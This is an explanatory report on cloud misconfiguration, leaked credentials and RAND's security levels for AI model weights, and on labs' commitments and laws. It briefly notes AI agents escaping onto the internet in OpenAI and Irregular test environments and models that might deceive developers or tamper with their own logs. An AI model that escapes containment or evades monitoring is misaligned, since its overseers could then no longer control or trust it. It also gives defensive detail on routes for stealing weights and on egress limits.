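Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In April 2024 criminals began logging in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copying data and demanding money. Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. Mandiant traced most of the passwords to malicious software on computers outside Snowflake, some of it active as early as 2020. The passwords for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the criminals used had already leaked, according to Mandiant's analysis (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024).

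According to Mandiant, as quoted by TechTarget, the affected accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. Some of their passwords had not been changed in four years, and no rule limited logins to trusted networks. Any one of these three ordinary controls would have stopped many of the thefts. A second factor would have been the most reliable, because changing passwords regularly does not stop a thief who has a recently leaked one, and network limits are hard to apply when many employees need to log in from outside the office.

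Customers were responsible for these settings, as they usually are in the cloud. A customer could have learned little about its own accounts from a security certificate for Snowflake. A SOC 2 report on a cloud provider typically lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, but the auditor doesn't test them.

Snowflake could have required a second factor from everyone but had left the choice to customers. In June 2024, CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reported that Snowflake was developing a plan to require it. Snowflake made the second factor the default for people in new accounts from October 2024. It also promised to block password-only logins by November 2025 but missed that date. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the final phase for between August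 and October 2026, up to two and a half years after the first known theft.

The delay occurred because many customers' programs also logged in with passwords. A program can't read a code from a phone, so each one needed a different way to log in. *Action Required*, a notice from Keboola, whose software connects to Snowflake, warned its customers that older setups would stop working. Providers can easily set defaults for new customers, but changing them for existing ones can break systems that those customers rely on.

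It is too early to measure how many thefts the full requirement prevents. It should stop thieves from logging in with only a password, but not from stealing a session that is already open or tricking an employee into approving a login. Trial accounts and the accounts customers use to share data with outsiders are exempt.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's storage defaults

In April 2023, Amazon began turning on the public-access block for every new bucket by default. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), buckets that customers created by hand through its website had come with the block since 2018, so the change only added it to buckets created by customers' own programs.

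Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) used data from thousands of the security company's customers. It found that the share of AWS buckets with a block on public access rose from 73 to 79 percent in a year, but the share that was public hardly changed, from 1.5 to 1.48 percent. On Microsoft's cloud, the public share of storage containers fell from 5 to 2.6 percent after Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023.

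Datadog concluded that safe defaults are extremely powerful, but its Microsoft figures support that better than its Amazon figures do. If new, blocked buckets alone had raised the share of AWS buckets that were blocked from 73 to 79 percent, they should also have diluted the public share from 1.5 to about 1.2 percent. Some owners may have lifted the block, for example to run a website, or Datadog's mix of customers may have changed. The comparison also can't show the full effect of Amazon's change, because the new default was already in place when Datadog published the 1.5 percent figure in November 2023.

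The Microsoft figures come closer to a before-and-after test. The share of public containers fell from 5 to 2.6 percent, but new private containers could explain the whole drop only if the total number of containers had nearly doubled in a year. Some owners probably also closed public access to old containers, perhaps because Microsoft's change drew attention to the problem.

None of these figures separates mistakes from intended publication. If most public buckets are websites, accidental exposures could have fallen sharply without changing the total much. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that adoption of public-access blocks was levelling off. Amazon's default block doesn't cover older buckets, but an owner can turn on the block for a whole account and forbid staff to change it.

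A lab's checkpoints are mostly recent, so the buckets that hold them are likely to have the block unless someone removed it. The defaults would give less protection to a store that researchers opened years ago and still use, as Microsoft's researchers did.

AWS machines can obtain their credentials in a safer way that guards against the type of credential theft that affected Capital One, but in 2024 customers had made it compulsory on only 32 percent of machines. Here too, old systems lagged behind new ones. The safer method was compulsory on 42 percent of machines less than two weeks old and 10 percent of those more than a year old. Datadog also found that 70 percent of machines had used only the safer method in the previous two weeks, so many owners could have made it compulsory without breaking anything.

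### Keys that come with the service

AWS has no comparable safe default for long-lived keys. The share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026, according to Datadog. On Google's cloud it rose from about 17 to 29 percent, while on Microsoft's it has fallen since 2024, to about 13 percent. Because the AWS figure counts only users who have an active key, some of the rise may come from companies giving new staff and programs short-lived credentials, which leaves a smaller group with older keys. Even so, the companies in that group are not following the 90-day rule.

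Default settings can also increase the risk. Microsoft's service for running AI models creates long-lived keys during setup, and 97 percent of the organisations using it leave them in place. On Amazon's equivalent service, only 17 percent of organisations use such keys. Microsoft's figure may include keys that are never used, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. These keys let someone query models but usually don't give access to the weights.

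Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting it only from trusted accounts or networks, a control that Snowflake's customers lacked. Datadog found such a limit somewhere in the AWS systems of 55 percent of organisations, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most applied it to individual buckets. Only 2.3 percent used the main tool for setting it across all their accounts, so a new bucket at most of these companies could easily lack the protection.

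### Periodic audits and continuous checks

Neto and colleagues argue for continuous checks because a setting can go wrong the day after an audit. If faults appear evenly through the year and a yearly audit catches all of them, each goes undetected for six months on average. Checking daily would cut that to 12 hours. A daily check can also cover all 1,000 buckets in the earlier example for less than an auditor would charge to sample 25.

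That 12-hour figure holds only if someone acts on the result. Capital One had logs and monitoring tools, but the OCC still listed ineffective handling of alerts among the bank's failings. Microsoft's alert about its sharing link and OpenAI's alert about its agents didn't stop either problem. Running the same checks more often would have produced the same alerts sooner, and probably many more false ones.

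A default avoids this problem because it works without anyone having to respond. For the three faults, it is therefore best to start with a provider's block where one exists, then run a daily check for whatever the block doesn't cover. A yearly audit is a poor way to find a public bucket because the bucket could stay exposed for months before the audit.

Auditors are more useful for questions that software can't answer. A program can report that an evaluation account can read every checkpoint, but a person has to decide whether it should. An auditor can also ask why a warning from March was still unresolved in September, and a regulator can require the board to answer. The value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and on whether anyone with authority reads the report, as Capital One's case shows.

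Audits and automated checks both depend on a complete list of what the company has. The OCC ordered Capital One's auditors to test whether management's technology inventory was complete. An AI lab needs the same test for its checkpoints, because a check of storage settings will miss any copy that isn't on the list. OpenAI overlooked such a copy when it shut down a model family.

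## What do the proposed security levels for AI labs require?

RAND's five security levels range from ordinary good practice to isolated, heavily guarded facilities, which RAND thought no lab could achieve in 2024. Defences against misconfiguration and leaked credentials begin at the lower levels, and the higher levels depend on them. A lab with advanced defences could therefore still leak a model's weights through one public storage bucket.

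*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) bases its security levels on what it would take to stop the attackers a lab might face, whereas standard frameworks let companies decide how strict their rules should be. RAND wrote the levels as guidance for security teams and policymakers, and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance test.

### Attackers and their routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and with their help sorted 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories. Four categories cover familiar attacks on software and logins: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as reconstructing a model from its answers), unusual access to networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through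 suppliers, and human intelligence gathering. RAND included a method if it found evidence that the method had been used, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

Attackers fall into five categories of operational capacity (OC), defined by people, time and money. The experts estimated how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed by each route against an average technology company. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them took further steps.

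RAND then assigned the defence against each route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. It also adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine them.

### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | A second login factor, least privilege, a log of who opens the weights |
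| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for logins, monitoring of settings, outside testing |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, two people to approve sensitive code |
| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists with a state's support, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, logs that nobody can edit |
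| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists with a top state's support, several years, $1 billion | A fully isolated network or special hardware, armed guards, nobody working on the system alone |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Most SL1 and SL2 requirements would be familiar to a well-run bank, and the experts largely agreed on them. But SL2 doesn't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

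From SL3 upwards, the lab has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access. It therefore needs independent layers of defence, each able to protect the weights even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team also grows, from at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more, at SL3 to about 100 people at SL4.

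At SL4 and SL5, security starts to override other goals. Under RAND's proposal, an SL4 lab's security team could veto product decisions, and an SL5 lab would leave a broken system offline if fixing it required plugging in an outside device.

### Where misconfiguration and leaked credentials fit

RAND lists misconfiguration as one way to bypass the main security system, along with forgotten copies and neglected ways of logging in. One of its examples is Microsoft's sharing link. It puts exposed credentials in a different category, with phishing and password guessing. The proposed security levels address both misconfiguration and exposed credentials in stages.

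| Level | Against misconfiguration | Against leaked credentials |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An internal search for weaknesses at least once a year | A second login factor and limited permissions |
| SL2 | Continuous monitoring of critical settings, and training on configuration errors | Physical security keys, secure storage for encryption keys, removal of unneeded permissions |
| SL3 | Software that enforces security rules, and frequent comparison with an approved setup | Access that expires unless someone renews it |
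| SL4 | Automated attempts to send data out of the weights' environment, to test its isolation | Network access only for verified devices |
| SL5 | Hardware that cannot output the weights, as one option | No back-up route for recovering a lost key |

Labs don't have to monitor their settings until SL2, which seems late for such a cheap measure. The credential measures also protect staff accounts better than those used by software, since requiring staff to log in with a security key wouldn't stop someone from using a leaked service-account key. SL2 does require the lab to track what each service can access, but RAND's list doesn't include searching public code for leaked keys, which is how researchers found many of the keys that AI companies have exposed.

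A lab could meet most of SL4 and still fail through one of these errors. RAND warns that spending more on defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another, and that a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive. Strictly, a lab with such a gap isn't at SL4, because it hasn't met the lower levels, but its managers might believe it is.

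Independent layers of security reduce the risk from misconfiguration. If each layer had a 10 percent chance of being seriously misconfigured at any moment (an invented figure), two layers would both be misconfigured 1 percent of the time, and all four layers in a four-layer system 0.01 percent. This calculation doesn't hold if one administrator's login controls all four layers, or if a researcher copies a checkpoint to an ordinary storage bucket outside them.

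For its 2026 report on research know-how, RAND asked experts which attack routes were feasible for which attackers. They rated misconfigurations and exposed credentials as feasible even for OC1, the weakest attackers. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so they require little skill.

### Reducing the number of copies

At SL1, a lab keeps its weights mainly in ordinary cloud storage. SL2 bans weights from laptops. Staff may still make extra copies on other servers, but the lab must either block copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for such copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

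The risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of being stored in a badly configured place (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one is stored that way is 4.9 percent with five copies and 39.5 percent with 50. The real chance surely varies between copies, and RAND singles out checkpoints left over from training and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete.

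A lab that serves a model to the public needs copies of the weights on many machines at once. The number of separately managed places that hold the weights probably matters more than the number of copies. A thousand copies under one automatically checked configuration may well be safer than ten copies, each set up by hand by a different researcher, although an error in the shared configuration would expose all thousand.

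The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that a lab can't be secure unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks restricted forms of access would ease this conflict, and its SL3 benchmark offers three:

- The lab provides a few narrow functions, such as sending text to the model and getting text back.
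- Up to 100 people run any code they like next to the weights, but the system limits how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 people work freely with the weights on machines that have no network connection, in a room where they can't bring in or take out storage devices.

### Egress limits

Model weights are large, so an egress limit can make them slow to copy out. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry one terabyte in about 13 minutes. At one megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 11.6 days.

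RAND suggests much tighter limits. At SL3, a lab could, for example, cap a server's output at 400 kilobytes an hour or give each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. At SL4, a hardware limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected environment and might cap the yearly total at 5 percent of the size of the weights.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often still work well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's actual size.

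| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 50 researchers' quotas of 1 gigabyte a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The third row shows that a limit can be looser than it seems. RAND suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the weights a year and, separately, allowing at most 50 accounts with quotas. At one researcher's quota, copying out a terabyte would take 83 years. But an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy out 60 percent of the model in a year, far above the 1 percent cap.

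An egress limit slows theft, which helps only if defenders notice it before it finishes. The median espionage intrusion in Google's data lasted 122 days, and a thief could take more than ten terabytes in that time at one megabyte a second. A lab would need a limit below about 95 kilobytes a second to make copying one terabyte take longer than 122 days.

RAND reports a heated debate about these limits. Some experts considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views may be right for different systems. A researcher who needs a few charts and test scores could work within a gigabyte a month, but the limits would restrict a public service much more. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 example allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens a second, enough for eight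 customers who each receive 50 tokens a second. A lab could add more protected environments, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but a thief with access to several could copy different parts of the model from each.

The limit on outgoing data also has to cover every route by which the weights could leave. If someone puts a checkpoint in a public bucket, outsiders can download it over the cloud provider's connection in minutes instead of days or years. This is one reason to limit copies of the weights first. RAND's move from software limits at SL3 to hardware limits at SL4 also helps, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting but can't increase the physical capacity of a cable.

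### Levels for research know-how

In July 2026 RAND published a second scheme, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack routes in the same nine categories and sets five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five tiers of attackers. RAND drew on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in May 2025.

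Egress limits do little to protect valuable techniques, because a researcher can explain one in a short conversation. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who reveal too much at conferences or parties. The scheme therefore relies mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal classification and software that looks for data leaving the company. ISL4 includes rooms shielded against radio signals and strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 bans remote work on protected research and may require living quarters on site.

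A lab can protect its weights and its research at different levels. RAND gives the example of a lab that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research because it expects thieves to go after the weights. That may be a sensible way to save money, but a thief who breaks into the research systems may find credentials for the better protected ones in source code or internal documents. RAND also warns that an AI coding assistant with wide access could reveal restricted information to staff who aren't entitled to see it, which is an ordinary permissions error.

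### Hardware protection and SL5

Encrypting a stored model doesn't protect it while it runs, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting them only inside an isolated part of a chip, which the machine's own administrators can't read. The chip can also provide cryptographic evidence, called attestation, of which program it is running. RAND includes the technique at SL4 and requires that the decryption key never leave the protected area and that the only program allowed to run there output only the model's answers.

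This would help against ordinary errors as well as spies. If a lab left the encrypted weights in a public bucket, a stranger could download them but couldn't run them. Normal encryption gives weaker protection, as the Capital One breach showed.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for large AI systems. It had advanced by early 2026 but still wasn't routine, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They report a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services, and no common attestation format across different makers' chips. Most projects protect models while they are answering users. Training has received less attention, although it produces the intermediate checkpoints that a lab is most likely to lose track of.

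For SL5, RAND also proposes storing the weights in a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting the weights. It suggests that such a device would be less vulnerable to configuration errors because it would have no setting to get wrong. RAND knew of no existing example in 2024. In the 2026 agenda, experts ranked a secure weight module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took into account how hard the work would be and how much of it others were already doing.

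The SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5, the highest level, achievable. Thiergart, who leads it with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, described it in May 2025 as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Its goal was to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart thought this would take government help and much simpler computer systems, because every added component gives attackers something else to exploit. It was still unclear whether a lab at SL5 could serve users at all. Some standard government methods wouldn't suit the labs, because security clearances take too long, many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

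### How far labs have got

Thiergart estimated in the same talk that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal judgement, because labs don't publish their levels, and the estimate is now a year and a half old.

The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to its weights, a kind of step SL3 calls for. OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint when it shut down a model family in July 2026. Keeping track of copies is an SL2 measure, so OpenAI had apparently not fully met that level in its research systems, even if it had more advanced defences elsewhere. This supports Thiergart's impression that labs were working on higher levels before finishing the lower ones, though one gap doesn't establish a lab's overall level.

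### Oversight data

None of these schemes grades how well a lab protects its oversight data. The RAND report covers only the theft of weights, not attacks that alter a system or shut it down. It does set rules for one kind of log, the record of who has used the weights. SL1 requires labs to keep this log, SL2 requires them to store it where nobody can edit it, and SL4 requires them to send it over a one-way connection to a separate network.

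A lab could use the same methods for transcripts, reasoning traces and monitor alerts, but no level requires it to. SL1 requires access controls on anything the security team classifies as sensitive. If the team doesn't classify transcripts that way, the lab could keep them in a database without a password and still meet the scheme's other requirements.

Oversight data is more like research know-how than weights, because even a small part of it can be valuable and many people need to read it. The ISL measures on need-to-know access and outgoing data would therefore suit it well. But those measures are about secrecy, and oversight data also has to be complete and accurate. A useful grade would have to cover whether the lab records every agent, whether an agent could change its own record, and how long the lab keeps each record.

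Stronger protection for the weights could make oversight harder. Gekker and colleagues list two obstacles to confidential computing: few monitoring tools work inside the protected area, and investigators can't easily inspect it after an incident. A lab that adopted the technology without solving these problems would protect its weights better but have poorer records of what its models did.

### Expert judgement, cost and proof

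The levels depend heavily on expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and some gave ranges or descriptions rather than scores, so RAND had to estimate the central view. Its report gives the number of routes open to states but not to lesser attackers as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. The experts disagreed most about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder those states.

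RAND replies that relying only on known attacks would be worse, because the most advanced ones rarely become public. It also rejected estimates that contradicted documented cases. The reply is convincing for SL4 and SL5, where there is little public evidence to use instead of estimates. Estimates are less necessary at the lower levels, since breach reports and scans provide plenty of evidence about misconfiguration and stolen passwords.

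The scoring can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. A route with a 15 percent chance of success gets a score of 1, so the level for that attacker may include no specific defence against it. If ten independent operations each had that chance, at least one would succeed about 80 percent of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the risk, and says the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Each success may be only one step towards the weights, so the chance of losing them could be lower than 80 percent. Even so, a level that is "likely to stop" an attacker gives much less assurance to a lab that faces constant attempts than to one that faces a single attempt.

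The scale may also be out of date, because it measures attackers by their staff, time and budget, and AI agents now do some of the work that used to require a skilled team. Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux, and in 2026 OpenAI's own agents found several previously unknown flaws within weeks. An attacker with an OC2 budget may now be able to do what RAND expected only of OC3. If so, a lab that met the 2024 benchmark for SL2 would no longer be safe from OC2 attackers.

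Cost is a serious objection from SL3 upwards, and the requirements would also hinder some safety research. RAND admits that many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Researchers could use the isolated room instead, but RAND says this costs more and is harder to scale up. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation of government secrecy programmes would slow AI companies down too much. In RAND's 2026 study, the experts mostly agreed that strong measures were both costly and necessary against top states, but disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified them. These objections are a good reason to apply the higher levels only to a lab's most dangerous models, but they don't justify skipping the monitoring of settings or the search for stray copies, which barely affect research.

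Outsiders also cannot check a lab's claim to have reached a level. RAND doesn't certify labs, and says that judging whether a real system meets the requirements is difficult and even controversial. Checking gets harder at higher levels, because labs at SL4 are supposed to keep important details of their defences secret. An independent auditor could inspect those details privately, and the experts in the 2026 agenda ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and ran the test environment where a misconfiguration let Claude models onto the internet. The agenda discloses the commercial interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

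Attestation could provide some proof without revealing secrets, since a chip can show a customer or regulator that it is running an approved program. Attestation can't show that the lab has no other copy of the weights on a less protected machine, so an auditor would still have to search for one.

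## What have AI companies promised, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they protect model weights against most criminals, though not against the most capable states. OpenAI doesn't publicly name the attackers it aims to stop. Even an amateur could copy a checkpoint left in an open storage bucket, bypassing all three companies' protections. A lab that found a checkpoint exposed this way, with no sign of a download, would probably not have to tell any AI regulator. California's AI law doesn't require a lab to report even a proven theft unless someone dies or is injured.

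### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly out of concern that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was a precaution, because Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

The security part of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to protect model weights from "most attackers". Anthropic's definition covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days.

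The standard also covers only "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process weights. An employee who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, is excluded. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's safeguards. That may be right about weapons, but people with permission to hold the model files probably leaked LLaMA and Miqu.

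Anthropic lists "misconfigured cloud resources" under one of the six attack routes it defends against. Its measures include configuration standards, a restricted list of places to store weights, and security reviews of infrastructure changes. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must log in with a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval.

Anthropic had also added limits on outbound data. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would be very unlikely to escape detection. It was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

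Outside auditors reviewed the design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attestations and hires outside testers to attack its systems.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

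The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 is only an industry recommendation, and it applies to models that could replace scarce weapons experts or greatly speed up research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but would follow them if it had a clear lead or if all its main competitors did the same.

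In an amended share-offering filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Under the policy, this requires an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out information important for judging the risk, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach SL4. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the parts that the public doesn't. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't test whether the security works.

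Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies and works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they can motivate a company without being ironclad, because falling short would be embarrassing. Embarrassment works best as a motive when outsiders can see the failure. They would notice a missed publication date, but they would learn of a stray checkpoint only if they found it or the company disclosed it.

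The policy also makes an unusually direct promise about oversight data. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". If it succeeds, its logs should have fewer gaps that could hide an intrusion.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels based on what a model can do. For models that could cause additional severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that could fully automate it.

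Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only security level 2+, partly because defenders could use AI too and partly because stronger security would slow innovation.

Two qualifications weaken the scheme. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals but not necessarily its measures, such as continuous monitoring of settings. It may also accept a lower security level if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, so one company's weak security could justify another's. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement. Google DeepMind mentions penetration tests of its infrastructure but does not promise that outsiders will carry them out.

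OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists controls that include encryption of weights, approval by more than one person, detailed access logs and limits on outgoing traffic. It doesn't name the attackers these controls are meant to stop. OpenAI grades models by how dangerous they are, but doesn't link a higher grade to stronger protection of the weights. It relies on SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification, and internal and external testing. The document is a public summary of what OpenAI prepares for European regulators, so the full version may be more specific.

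| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What leads to stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | States that target it, insiders with access to weights | Dangerous capabilities, but SL4 only alongside the industry |
| Google DeepMind | At level 2+, insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing | At level 2+, the most capable states | Dangerous capabilities, unless it judges existing security adequate |
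| OpenAI | None named | None named | No public link between capability and weight security |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its agents' escape. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its protections into three stages: research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which models have tools.

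These changes mainly address what models do, not how the company protects stored checkpoints. More monitoring also produces more transcripts and alerts to keep secure.

Meta is among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promises to limit access to its riskiest models and protect them against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous category, it promises this protection only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which gives Meta considerable discretion. xAI's 2025 risk framework aims to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", so it makes no claim about theft by states.

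### How the promises scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. They work or worked at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They drew the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

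Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A policy that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another but would still fall well short of the standard.

Security against theft of weights falls under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 percent and the best combination scored 54 percent. That category also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so these scores don't measure security alone. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them, which leaves outsiders little to check. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit.

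The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its policy describes. One of the study's researchers helped write the scheme that the standard comes from, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The study predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, so its ranking may be out of date.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

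The security chapter requires each company to define which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Anthropic excludes insiders who can access weights, which fits poorly with this requirement, though the company may cover them in its separate compliance documents.

Under the chapter, companies should also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. This is probably the chapter's most useful measure against accidental exposure, and a complete register should prevent lapses like OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint.

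A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights. The chapter has no comparable protection for transcripts or monitor alerts.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for that security. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break.

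Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. Unauthorised access to weights or their theft counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a stolen model could circulate for months before anyone had to report it. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. That might include an agent that tampers with its own logs, but developers would not have to report logs lost because of a misconfigured setting.

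The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering exposures. It counted the "inadvertent release" of model weights as a safety incident if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The state later agreed to changes that made the law much more like California's, though it kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

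| Rule | Weights | Logs and monitoring data | Exposure without proven access | Proven theft that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Covered | No separate protection | Probably no report | Report within five days |
| California SB 53 | Covered through the company's own framework | No separate protection | No report | No report |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Probably no report | Probably no report |

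Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law, so none yet requires a company to protect its weights or logs, or to report an exposure.

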